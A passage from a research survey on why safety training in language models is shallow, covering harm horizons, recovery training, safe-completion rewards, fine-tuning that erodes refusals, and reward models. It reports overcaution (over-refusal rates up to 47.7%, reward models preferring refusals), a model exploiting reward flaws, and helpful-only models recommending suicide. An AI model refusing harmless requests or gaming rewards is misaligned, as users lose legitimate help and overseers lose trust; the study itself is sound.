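A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so training that changes the first token also changes later predictions as a side effect. Young's main result on divergence is that the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to $I_t$ when the pressure against harm is weak. This result assumes separate parameters for each position. Without that assumption, the divergence can be well above zero beyond the horizon, but the changes there are uncorrelated with harm.

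A KL divergence of 0.5 late in a response, as measured in the previous section, may therefore be only such a side effect. Testing this would require measuring how likely the trained model is to return to a refusal at that point and comparing the result with the base model. Young proposes this test, but the paper contains no experiments.

Bach and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They listed the tokens that the base model favoured most strongly over the trained model when both read harmful responses. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, not harmful content. They take this as a sign that safety training stopped before it was complete, but side effects would probably also produce differences in formatting.

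They attribute the fading signal to the structure of the model. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many parts of the loss, while the signal for a late token passes through a long context that dilutes it. This argument is qualitative and applies to anything a language model learns by predicting text token by token. It may help explain why general training also changes the start of a response most, but it doesn't explain why safety would be shallower than helpfulness.

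Young's theory also takes the harm score as given. In practice the score comes from a reward model, which may have its own horizon. If its score depends mostly on the opening of a response, training will be shallow even for requests where the real harm depends on later sentences.

### When the responses are written in advance

Young's gradient averages over responses that the model generates, as in reinforcement learning. Imitation training and DPO use fixed responses, in which every token can produce a gradient. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* attributes shallowness in these two methods to a base model's existing ability to continue a refusal.

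Under the paper's definition of autoregressive consistency, the model gives each actual next token after some position in a response a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ close to zero. Small changes in the model's internal scores then barely affect its predictions, so the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the scores. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is about 0.14. The first update therefore hardly changes the predictions for these late tokens, so the model remains confident about them and the same argument applies to the next update. The proof covers a limited number of steps with a sufficiently small learning rate.

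The measured probabilities are much lower than the proof assumes. The researchers gave the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability of each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They regard this as a weaker form of the property the proof assumes, since a text can usually continue in several equally good ways.

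That description is reasonable, but the proof no longer supports it. At a probability of 0.5, the bound $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 1, and the part of the gradient it limits is always smaller than that. In imitation training, the gradient on the score of the correct token is one minus its probability. A refusal opening that the base model considers 1% likely gets a gradient of 0.99, and a later token at 0.5 still gets 0.5, so the signal falls by only about half. Much of what remains probably teaches the model to prefer one wording of a refusal over another, such as "I can't help" over "I'm unable to assist", which does nothing for safety.

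Like refusals, the harmful answers became more predictable after their first few tokens, and the paper's standard example of predictable text is program code. A helpful answer should therefore also produce its strongest training signal where the next token is hard to predict. This includes the opening and any later point where the answer could go wrong, such as the total of a bill.

In DPO, a pair's weight shrinks as the model learns the pair, which can add to the effect because the same weight applies to every token. If the opening words alone produce a large margin, the late tokens also lose weight, even if the model has learned nothing from them.

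### Teaching a model to turn back

If safety is shallow because training rarely includes the beginnings of harmful answers, adding them should make it deeper. Qi and colleagues tested this with "recovery examples", which consist of a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. Neither human writers nor the model would normally produce such examples because the text isn't coherent.

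"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests. The refusal began immediately half the time, and otherwise followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Ordinary instructions, paired with responses the model had given before this fine-tuning, made up the larger part of the training objective and kept the model's other behaviour stable.

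Retraining markedly increased the model's divergence from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers. Its behaviour changed too, so the increase was not a mere side effect. Given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content 57% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the retrained model. Retraining reduced the win rate on general requests only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

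This is good evidence that shallowness is not inherent in safety, because a small change in the data made the effect much deeper while the goal and the type of loss stayed the same. However, the experiment used only one model, which had already been through safety training, and a win rate on general requests is weak evidence about over-refusal.

Young's recovery penalty is a theoretical version of the same idea. It presents the model with harmful beginnings and adds a cost at each position where the model fails to produce a token such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, the ideal model raises the log-odds of these recovery tokens by a fixed amount $b$, which depends on the strength of the penalty:

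$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{base}}}{1 - p_{\text{base}}} + b$$

With $b = 5$, a recovery probability of 1% rises to 60%, and the KL divergence at that position is about 2.1. Deep in a harmful answer, the base model might give recovery tokens a probability of one in a million. Raising that to 50% requires $b = 13.8$ and produces a divergence of about 6.2, more than three times what Bach and colleagues measured at the very start of ordinary responses to harmful prompts.

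Young concludes that deeper safety may reduce a model's fluency or knowledge somewhat, because it moves the model further from its base. The loss may be smaller than these figures suggest. Young notes in the appendix that the recovery term averages over the harmful beginnings that developers supply, while the drift penalty averages over the model's own responses. If a model almost never writes such beginnings, the way it continues them can change a great deal without affecting ordinary use, which fits the small drop in win rate that Qi and colleagues found.

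Bach and colleagues' results also suggest that a large divergence does little damage to general knowledge. In one experiment, they suppressed the base model's favoured tokens while the model was writing, which raised the divergence from 1.8 to 10 at the start and from 0.5 to 6 later on. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. Most other scores changed by less than a point, but the score on a toxicity test fell from 53.3% to 48.6%. When they trained similar changes into four models, MMLU accuracy changed by less than one point in each. These are mostly multiple-choice tests, so they can't show whether longer answers got worse or whether the models refused more harmless requests.

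### Curriculum training keeps the DPO loss

Young argues that deeper safety requires a different objective. Kumar and colleagues' staged training, which goes from easy to hard preference pairs, seems to contradict this because it keeps the DPO formula.

They measured how far training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training. A reduction of 3.3 makes a typical token about 27 times less likely, so ordinary DPO still had a substantial effect well past the opening. This shows the limits of applying Young's gradient to DPO, which trains on every token of a rejected response whether or not the model would write it.

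With staged training, the probability of unsafe tokens fell further throughout the response. The total reduction over the first 128 tokens roughly tripled, and the reduction at positions 20 to 100 grew by a factor of 2.7, so the later tokens' share of the total hardly changed. A lower probability for unsafe tokens also does not show what the model would write instead, which could be a refusal or a different unsafe wording.

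Replacing the frozen comparison model between stages also changes the objective more than the formula suggests. It resets all margins to 0 and every pair's weight to 0.5, so the model can learn from those pairs again. It also lets the model drift further from its starting point, because the penalty applies only to drift within a stage. But these effects can't explain the whole 13.6 percentage point reduction in harmful responses from staged training, because a version that kept one comparison model throughout and only introduced harder pairs gradually achieved 9.7 of those points.

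Helpfulness declined little. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero, and scores on two tests of knowledge and common sense were within about three points of ordinary DPO's.

### Moving the decision to a later point

A model that assesses a request before answering doesn't have to decide in its first word. If the harm horizon explains where training acts, the effect of training should move with the decision. *ShallowDefend* finds that the divergence peaks around the token that states the decision. Overwriting that decision changed the safety of the reply in both directions, so the decision controls much of what follows. Training also made the reply itself safer, so its effect did not end entirely at the decision.

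*SAVeR²* goes further and rewards several parts of the response, so a refusal alone no longer earns the full reward. Another language model scores whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of malicious content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice.

The method also addresses the fading training signal. Before reinforcement learning, it discards prompts that the model already handles well, because these provide almost no gradient, and favours prompts of moderate difficulty. Training converged steadily on the selected prompts but did not converge on randomly chosen ones.

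Yet safety that extends through the whole response doesn't prevent over-refusal. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average results on two safety benchmarks and three over-refusal benchmarks.

| Model | Safe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| *SAVeR²* without harmless look-alike prompts | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| *SAVeR²* with harmless look-alike prompts | 96.1% | 22.3% |

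Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones cut over-refusal by more than half and lowered safety by about three points, but the model still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as it had before safety training. Evidently, making safety extend deeper into a response is a separate problem from teaching the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The model largely kept its ability in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Its average score fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while the averages for a smaller and a larger model rose slightly. *SAVeR²* trains on such tasks alongside safety and removes the part of each safety update that would work against them, so these scores don't show the effect of deeper safety on these abilities without that protection.

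### Explaining the problem without a stock refusal

A typical response in safety data opens with a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated these two parts and fine-tuned base models on different versions of the same 256 safety examples, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns show how often the model properly answered harmless prompts that look harmful, from XSTest and a similar test, OKTest. The last two show how often it complied with harmful requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

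| Safety responses used in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason, with the refusal at the end | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Varied refusals, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
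| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Without the stock refusal, the model answered far more harmless prompts and only slightly more harmful ones. Moving the refusal to the end produced at least about half of this improvement, so its position also matters. Surprisingly, a friendly opening caused nearly as much over-refusal as an apology. The over-refusal therefore comes less from the refusal's wording than from using the same opening every time, which the model can easily learn to associate with words like "kill" or "shoot".

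In another experiment that supports this, Kim and Kim added the refusal only to the roughly 51 training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its behaviour on most of the other tested words changed little.

The average score on six general tests was 54.1 with the full refusal and 53.3 with the reason alone. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern as Llama. The models learned by imitation, so the results don't test Young's theory of reinforcement learning. Kim and Kim also did not measure whether safety reached deeper into the response. But the experiment shows that much of the over-refusal came from how the examples were written, since the requests and the reasons for declining them were the same in both versions.

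### Rewarding what comes after the refusal

Developers have been moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives. The most prominent example is OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which presented the method behind GPT-5's safety training.

Their criticism of refusal training is that it depends too much on how a request sounds. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a firework composition in full, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Safe-completion training judges the response instead. The model can answer directly, give only general and harmless information, or decline with a reason and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a reward of

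$$r = h \times s$$

where $s$ rates its safety and $h$ its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe response gets nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, so a refusal that points the user to something useful can still earn a good reward.

Under Young's theory, rewarding some refusals more than others preserves a training signal after the refusal has begun. Suppose a model already refuses 99% of harmful requests, and the remaining 1% of responses earn no reward. Half of its refusals are bare and earn 0.1, and half offer good alternatives and earn 0.5. The choice between refusing and complying then has an information value of only about 0.001, while the choice between the two kinds of refusal has an information value of 0.04. If every refusal earned the same reward, the second value would be zero.

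Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods in a pair of models meant to differ only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on malicious and harmless ones. Its failures were less severe, and its safe responses were more helpful. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 gave similar results, although those models also differ in many other ways.

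OpenAI also changed its policy to allow general information in some cases that previously required a refusal, so part of the gain in helpfulness may come from the more permissive rules rather than the reward. The helpfulness scores cover only responses that the grader considered safe, so the two averages also come from somewhat different sets of responses.

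## Whether later training erodes safety faster than helpfulness

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant further, for example on medical questions or on a company's own documents. If safety depends on a few words at the start of a response, while helpfulness draws on much more of the model, this further training should damage safety first. Some experiments find this, but others find hardly any loss of safety. The result depends largely on how strongly the training changes the model and what the new data contain.

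### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Guo, Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on examples without harmful content or refusals from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They either updated all the model's parameters or used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses to harmful requests, and their accuracy on MMLU and on BoolQ, a reading test with yes/no questions.

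| Model and training | Harmful responses | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 6.2% | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| 100 examples, all parameters | 75.4% | 55.0% | 75.3% |
| 5,000 examples, all parameters | 71.2% | 28.0% | 72.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen, before | 7.3% | 74.3% | 85.9% |
| 100 examples, all parameters | 63.6% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
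| 5,000 examples, all parameters | 57.9% | 50.6% | 77.5% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 4.5% | 74.2% | 86.6% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 9.1% | 71.7% | 86.6% |

When all parameters were trainable, 100 examples removed most of the refusals, while accuracy fell much less. With 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU accuracy also dropped to 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, 100 examples left both models slightly safer than before. The clearest asymmetry was in Llama after 5,000 examples with LoRA, where harmful responses rose by 39 points and MMLU accuracy fell by only 3. Qwen's safety hardly changed with the same training.

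MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, whereas models largely learn to refuse later. A fairer comparison would use a skill that was also added by fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues tried this by training the models first on science questions (SciQ) or questions about news articles (MUSE-News), and then on 100 Alpaca examples.

| Task and model | Original score | After task training | After 100 Alpaca examples |
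|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| MUSE-News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| MUSE-News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

They conclude that these abilities are much more robust than safety because their scores fell by fewer points. But in three of the four cases the model ended up below its original score, so it lost whatever the task training had added. Only Qwen on MUSE-News kept most of its gain. When losses are measured as a share of what fine-tuning had taught, the skills look about as fragile as the refusals.

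Training that lowers MMLU to 28% is also a poor model of what developers do. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should judge safety in models that have improved at the new task. They used LoRA to train four chat models on five harmless datasets, including school maths and science questions, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts after each of five passes through the data.

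Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered. After the last pass, which usually gave the highest task accuracy, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. Qwen 3 4B had become safer, and only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was more harmful on average. Testing models after only one pass could therefore show a loss of safety that more training would have reversed.

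Other studies also found only small changes in safety. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), training Gemma 2 2B on coding problems moved its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98.5% to 98.8%. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that training on a harmless dataset raised the success rate of attacks by at most 2.5 points, while scores on general tests stayed stable.

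In models published online, knowledge and reasoning can decline more than safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B with Meta's own chat version. The relatives scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety and 9.5 points lower on knowledge and reasoning. Without the untuned base model and a model whose refusals had been deliberately removed, the gaps are 3.3 and 10.1 points. The relatives of a small Qwen model showed no average loss of safety. Points on different tests are not equivalent, but these results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that safety erodes first.

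### Why refusals might be easier to lose

One explanation is that safety depends on a few tokens. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared a Qwen chat model with its base model on safe responses to harmful prompts and identified the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most. They include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma. Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens had almost no effect. But blocking all 50 raised successful attacks only to 41.5%. A few tokens can evidently produce refusals, but most of the base model's existing safety did not depend on them.

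When Wang and colleagues trained the chat model on maths problems with some harmful examples mixed in, its confidence in the safety tokens fell along with its safety. That is only a correlation, and the data were not harmless. Their defence provides better evidence. It holds the probabilities of the safety tokens close to their original values during fine-tuning, and this preserved much of the models' safety with little loss of task accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not look for a corresponding set of helpfulness tokens.

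A second explanation concerns the shape of the loss surface, meaning how a model's performance changes as its parameters move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define a model's utility for a skill as the average log-probability it gives to ideal responses. Near a well-trained model, a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ reduces this utility by about

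$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's predictions. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the same step costs a hundred times as much in the first. Springer and colleagues find that for safe responses a few steep directions account for most of the curvature. Among billions of parameters, an unrelated update should almost never point along those few directions, so harmless training ought to be safe.

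Their explanation for why it often isn't is that training does not move in a straight line. With $g$ as the gradient of the new task and $t$ as training time, the parameters move by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

Even if $g$ has no component along the steep directions, the second term can have one. Movement along them then grows with $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of the movement, so early in training it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

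The proof assumes that the model starts out optimal, and it applies to any skill that meets its conditions, including medical accuracy. Safety would erode faster than helpfulness only if its curvature were steeper or it were more strongly coupled to the new task. Springer and colleagues measured curvature only for safety, and their experiments did not test the fourth-power law. They found that a score measuring how much weight changes overlapped with the steep directions usually distinguished damaging datasets from harmless ones when they trained all parameters, but not when they used LoRA.

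Guo and colleagues found that the steepest directions held 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science answers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the steepness in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers. They conclude that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing, but that the model still recognises harm.

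These measurements may reflect stock refusals more than safety. Refusals resemble one another much more than science answers do, so their gradients point in similar directions. The gradients are also close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse, and they grow as refusal becomes less certain. The rise in steepness could therefore partly result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it.

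Simpler tests in the same paper support the idea of a broken route. In a Llama model that had received extra safety training before the Alpaca examples, starting the response with "I'm sorry" cut harmful responses from 59.6% to 2.1%. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples brought the harmful response rate back to zero, and 50 were enough after 5,000 Alpaca examples.

### Narrow behaviour is easier to reverse

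*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers an explanation based on how varied the responses are. Imitation training raises the probability of the token in the example and lowers the others, especially those that are currently most likely. A model that nearly always opens a refusal in the same way puts a lot of probability on one token, so training on examples that begin differently can lower that token's probability a lot.

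They call this pull away from the current behaviour the rebound force. In a simplified case where changes to a token's score carry over unchanged between prompts, it is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\,p_{\text{safe}} \sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; p_{\text{unsafe}} \sum_i b_i^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of token $i$ when the response turns out safe, and $b_i$ is its probability when the response turns out unsafe. Suppose 90% of responses are safe and unsafe ones begin with one of ten equally likely words. If every safe response begins with the same word, the force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If safe responses also begin with one of ten equally likely words, the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, about eleven times weaker. The later training data add a second force, which can oppose the rebound or strengthen it.

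Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with four safety datasets, from a fixed refusal template to responses in varied styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets lost their safety faster afterwards, even when the later training used only Alpaca and the comparison started from the same safety rate. All four datasets had the same goal, so at least part of the fragility comes from how people write refusals. Helpful responses are usually more varied, which would protect them. The theory covers imitation training with limited data, and the researchers leave DPO and reinforcement learning to future work.

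Misbehaviour was just as reversible. After the team trained models on bad advice that made them misbehave broadly, a few steps of training on good data removed most of the effect. The longer models had originally trained on a behaviour, the faster they relearned it, whether it was safety, misbehaviour, or writing positive or negative film reviews. The quick recovery of refusals is therefore not specific to safety.

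### Do models drift back toward their pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes models as elastic, meaning that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining when further training disturbs it. The paper treats training as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Under the paper's assumptions, training on a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

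This argument isn't specific to harm, and one of the experiments covers helpful behaviour. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on Alpaca, truthful answers or safe responses, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained later checkpoints on text written by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on text written by later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier text gave a lower training loss in every case. Averaged over the comparisons for each dataset, the loss was 16% lower for Alpaca, 11% for truthful answers and only 5% for safe responses.

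By this measure, models resist helpfulness training at least as much as safety training. The measure is indirect, because text from an earlier checkpoint may simply be easier to predict. In the team's other experiment, models trained on more good data deteriorated faster when given bad data, but that experiment covered only safety and the sentiment of film reviews, not helpfulness.

Elasticity can still produce an asymmetry. Much of what makes an answer useful, such as knowing tax law, comes from pretraining, so a model that drifts back towards its pretrained behaviour keeps it. If this is right, safety should last longer when it is also part of pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on school maths. Models that had learned safety only during instruction tuning became much easier to attack, while those with safety in their pretraining were only slightly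 affected.

### Refusals that survive attempts to remove them

Developers sometimes train "helpful-only" models to comply with every request, so that refusals don't interfere with tests for dangerous capabilities. This training doesn't always remove refusal cleanly, which suggests that refusal is more than a thin layer. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examined five such models and found that most complied with almost all harmful requests, but the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused and that of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 and an open model called Jinx also frequently disavowed their harmful responses when the user asked about them afterwards.

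The researchers did not know how developers had trained these models, so the remaining refusals could reflect deep safety training or only a light attempt to remove refusal. Their experiments show that refusal can come from pretraining. After they trained several base models only on harmless maths conversations, some of the models often refused harmful requests. For those models, drifting back toward pretrained behaviour would not necessarily reduce refusal.

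Removing refusals also changed other behaviour. Most of the five models confirmed users' delusions, and three sometimes gave harmful or hostile responses to harmless questions. Most still helped with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a helpful-only version of GPT-4o recommended suicide to users unprompted, and further training on harmless human-written data made this worse. Refusal is evidently tied to a model's other behaviour, which is inconsistent with refusal being a separate filter.

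### The training method affects where refusal is stored

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models to refuse: imitating responses, imitating responses that begin with reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which learns from preference pairs. They then swapped internal activations between harmful and harmless prompts to see which attention heads and MLP blocks affected refusal. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while MLP blocks process each position separately.

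How concentrated refusal is depends on both the training method and the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single attention head had the largest effect after plain imitation, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, one MLP block near the end of the model dominated, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several blocks. In Gemma 2 9B, refusal was spread evenly after both plain imitation and ORPO, but unevenly after training with reasoning. In Qwen3 8B, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods.

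Spreading refusal out did not solve the other problems. Gemma trained with ORPO gave no harmful responses on one set of attacks but refused 31.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. With reasoning, 7.9% of its responses to the attacks were harmful, but it refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts. The ORPO runs used different data, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Nguyen and colleagues did not train the models further, so it is still unknown whether widely spread refusal lasts longer.

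### Helpfulness gets practice and refusal does not

Ordinary fine-tuning data consist of requests and helpful answers, so the model gets no practice at refusing. Adding a few safety examples often prevents the loss of safety, which suggests that this lack of practice contributes to it.

Models also lose helpfulness when later training doesn't reinforce it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and some then responded to safety prompts with a single letter or word. These models had lost most of their usefulness as general assistants. But the automated judge labelled many of the meaningless responses unsafe, so it counted a loss of helpfulness as a loss of safety.

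A lack of safety practice is not enough by itself to damage safety, though. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared training a model on human-written answers to ordinary questions with training it on its own answers. The model's own answers damaged safety far less, presumably because learning from them required little change. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that safety also survives reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as rewards for correct maths answers, possibly because the model again learns from its own responses.

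A fair test would begin with a base model and teach it two new habits in the same stage: refusing harmful requests and, say, asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Both would need equally many examples with equally varied wording, and the model should learn both equally well. Copies of the model would then train on one of three kinds of data:

- examples that rehearse the clarifying questions but contain no refusals, as in most current studies
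- examples that rehearse refusals but contain no clarifying questions
- examples of an unrelated task that rehearse neither

The researchers would compare what share of its original gain each habit loses, both at several points in training and after the same overall change in the model's predictions. They would also have to count incoherent responses separately. If refusal is inherently more fragile, it should fade faster than the clarifying questions when the model trains on the unrelated task. If practice explains the difference, the first two kinds of data should give mirror-image results. There are already signs of this, since models trained on safety data alone tend to refuse harmless requests too.

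## Why reward models stop distinguishing between safe responses

Safety can stop improving well before later training erodes it. Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward, so once every response earns the top safety score, the safety reward no longer changes the model. A curt refusal then earns as much as one that explains the danger and suggests a useful alternative. Helpfulness scores usually differ more between responses, because most come from ranking responses against one another.

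### Equal rewards cancel out

The effect is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of $G$ responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

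Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If a model writes eight safe responses to a harmful request and each scores 1, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all eight advantages are 0. Only the KL penalty then contributes to the update.

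Suppose a helpfulness reward gives the same eight responses 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.19, and the advantages run from −1.6 to +1.6. Training on this reward would still teach the model to prefer the more useful refusals.

One unsafe response in a group restores the safety signal. If seven responses score 1 and one scores 0, the unsafe response gets an advantage of −2.65 and each safe one gets +0.38. But such groups become rare as the model improves. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per prompt, and the table shows how many groups of that size would contain no unsafe response if all prompts were equally risky.

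| Unsafe responses overall | Groups of 16 with no unsafe response |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

In practice failures cluster on certain prompts, so even more groups would contain none.

Some algorithms compare each reward with the average over a whole batch of prompts. Eight equally safe responses to one prompt may then all get the same positive advantage. This still doesn't change the model on average, because the updates reinforce whatever the model happened to write and cancel out over many samples.

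Real reward models seldom give exactly equal scores, but tiny differences can affect training as much as large ones. If the eight scores ran from 0.992 to 0.998 instead of from 0.2 to 0.8, with the same relative spacing, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. This is useful if the differences reflect real quality. But if they reflect a quirk of the reward model, such as a slightly higher score for one stock phrase, the language model learns the quirk as strongly as if the score gap were large.

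### How DeepSeek scored safety and helpfulness

The way a reward model is trained can make it likely to give safe responses similar scores. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the responses in each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset. For safety, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled only "safe" or "unsafe", and these labels don't rank one safe response above another.

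The safety dataset has more prompts, but it doesn't indicate which of two safe responses is better. A reward model trained on single labels learns to score every safe response near the maximum, whether it is a good refusal or a poor one. Training on pairs pushes the scores of good and poor refusals apart if the pairs include two safe responses of different quality. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data also consisted of pairs, but they contained so few excellent refusals that the trained model's responses scored higher than nearly all the examples.

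DeepSeek also assigned each general query to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset, and scored responses only with that dataset's reward, apart from rewards for format and language. A model that declined a dangerous request therefore received no extra reward for adding a useful alternative. OpenAI's safe-completion reward avoids this by multiplying the safety score by the helpfulness score, so two perfectly safe responses can still receive different rewards if one is more helpful.

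This doesn't prove that safety stalled in DeepSeek-R1. A classifier's scores can vary among safe responses, though the variation reflects the classifier's confidence, not the response's quality. DeepSeek also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training led the model to exploit flaws in the reward. This left little time for either safety or helpfulness preferences to affect the model.

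### Reward models that simply prefer refusals

A reward model can also get a high safety score without detecting harm, as Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models did. The two researchers trained 54 reward models in all on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or both, using three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2 and three random seeds. The table shows how often the models scored the right response higher on XSTest.

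| Training pairs | Should refuse | Should answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% | 75.0% |

A rule that always preferred the refusal would score 100% when refusing is correct and 0% when it isn't, averaging 50%. The harmlessness-only models averaged barely more, so they had learned to prefer refusals rather than to recognise harm. Used as a reward, such a model would favour refusing almost everything.

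The helpfulness-only models learned an equally crude rule in the opposite direction, so crude rules aren't limited to safety. Their rule also failed on helpfulness. LLMBar tests whether a model can spot a response that looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. On its four adversarial sets, the helpfulness-only models chose the right response only 21% to 41% of the time, compared with 64% to 74% for the harmlessness-only models.

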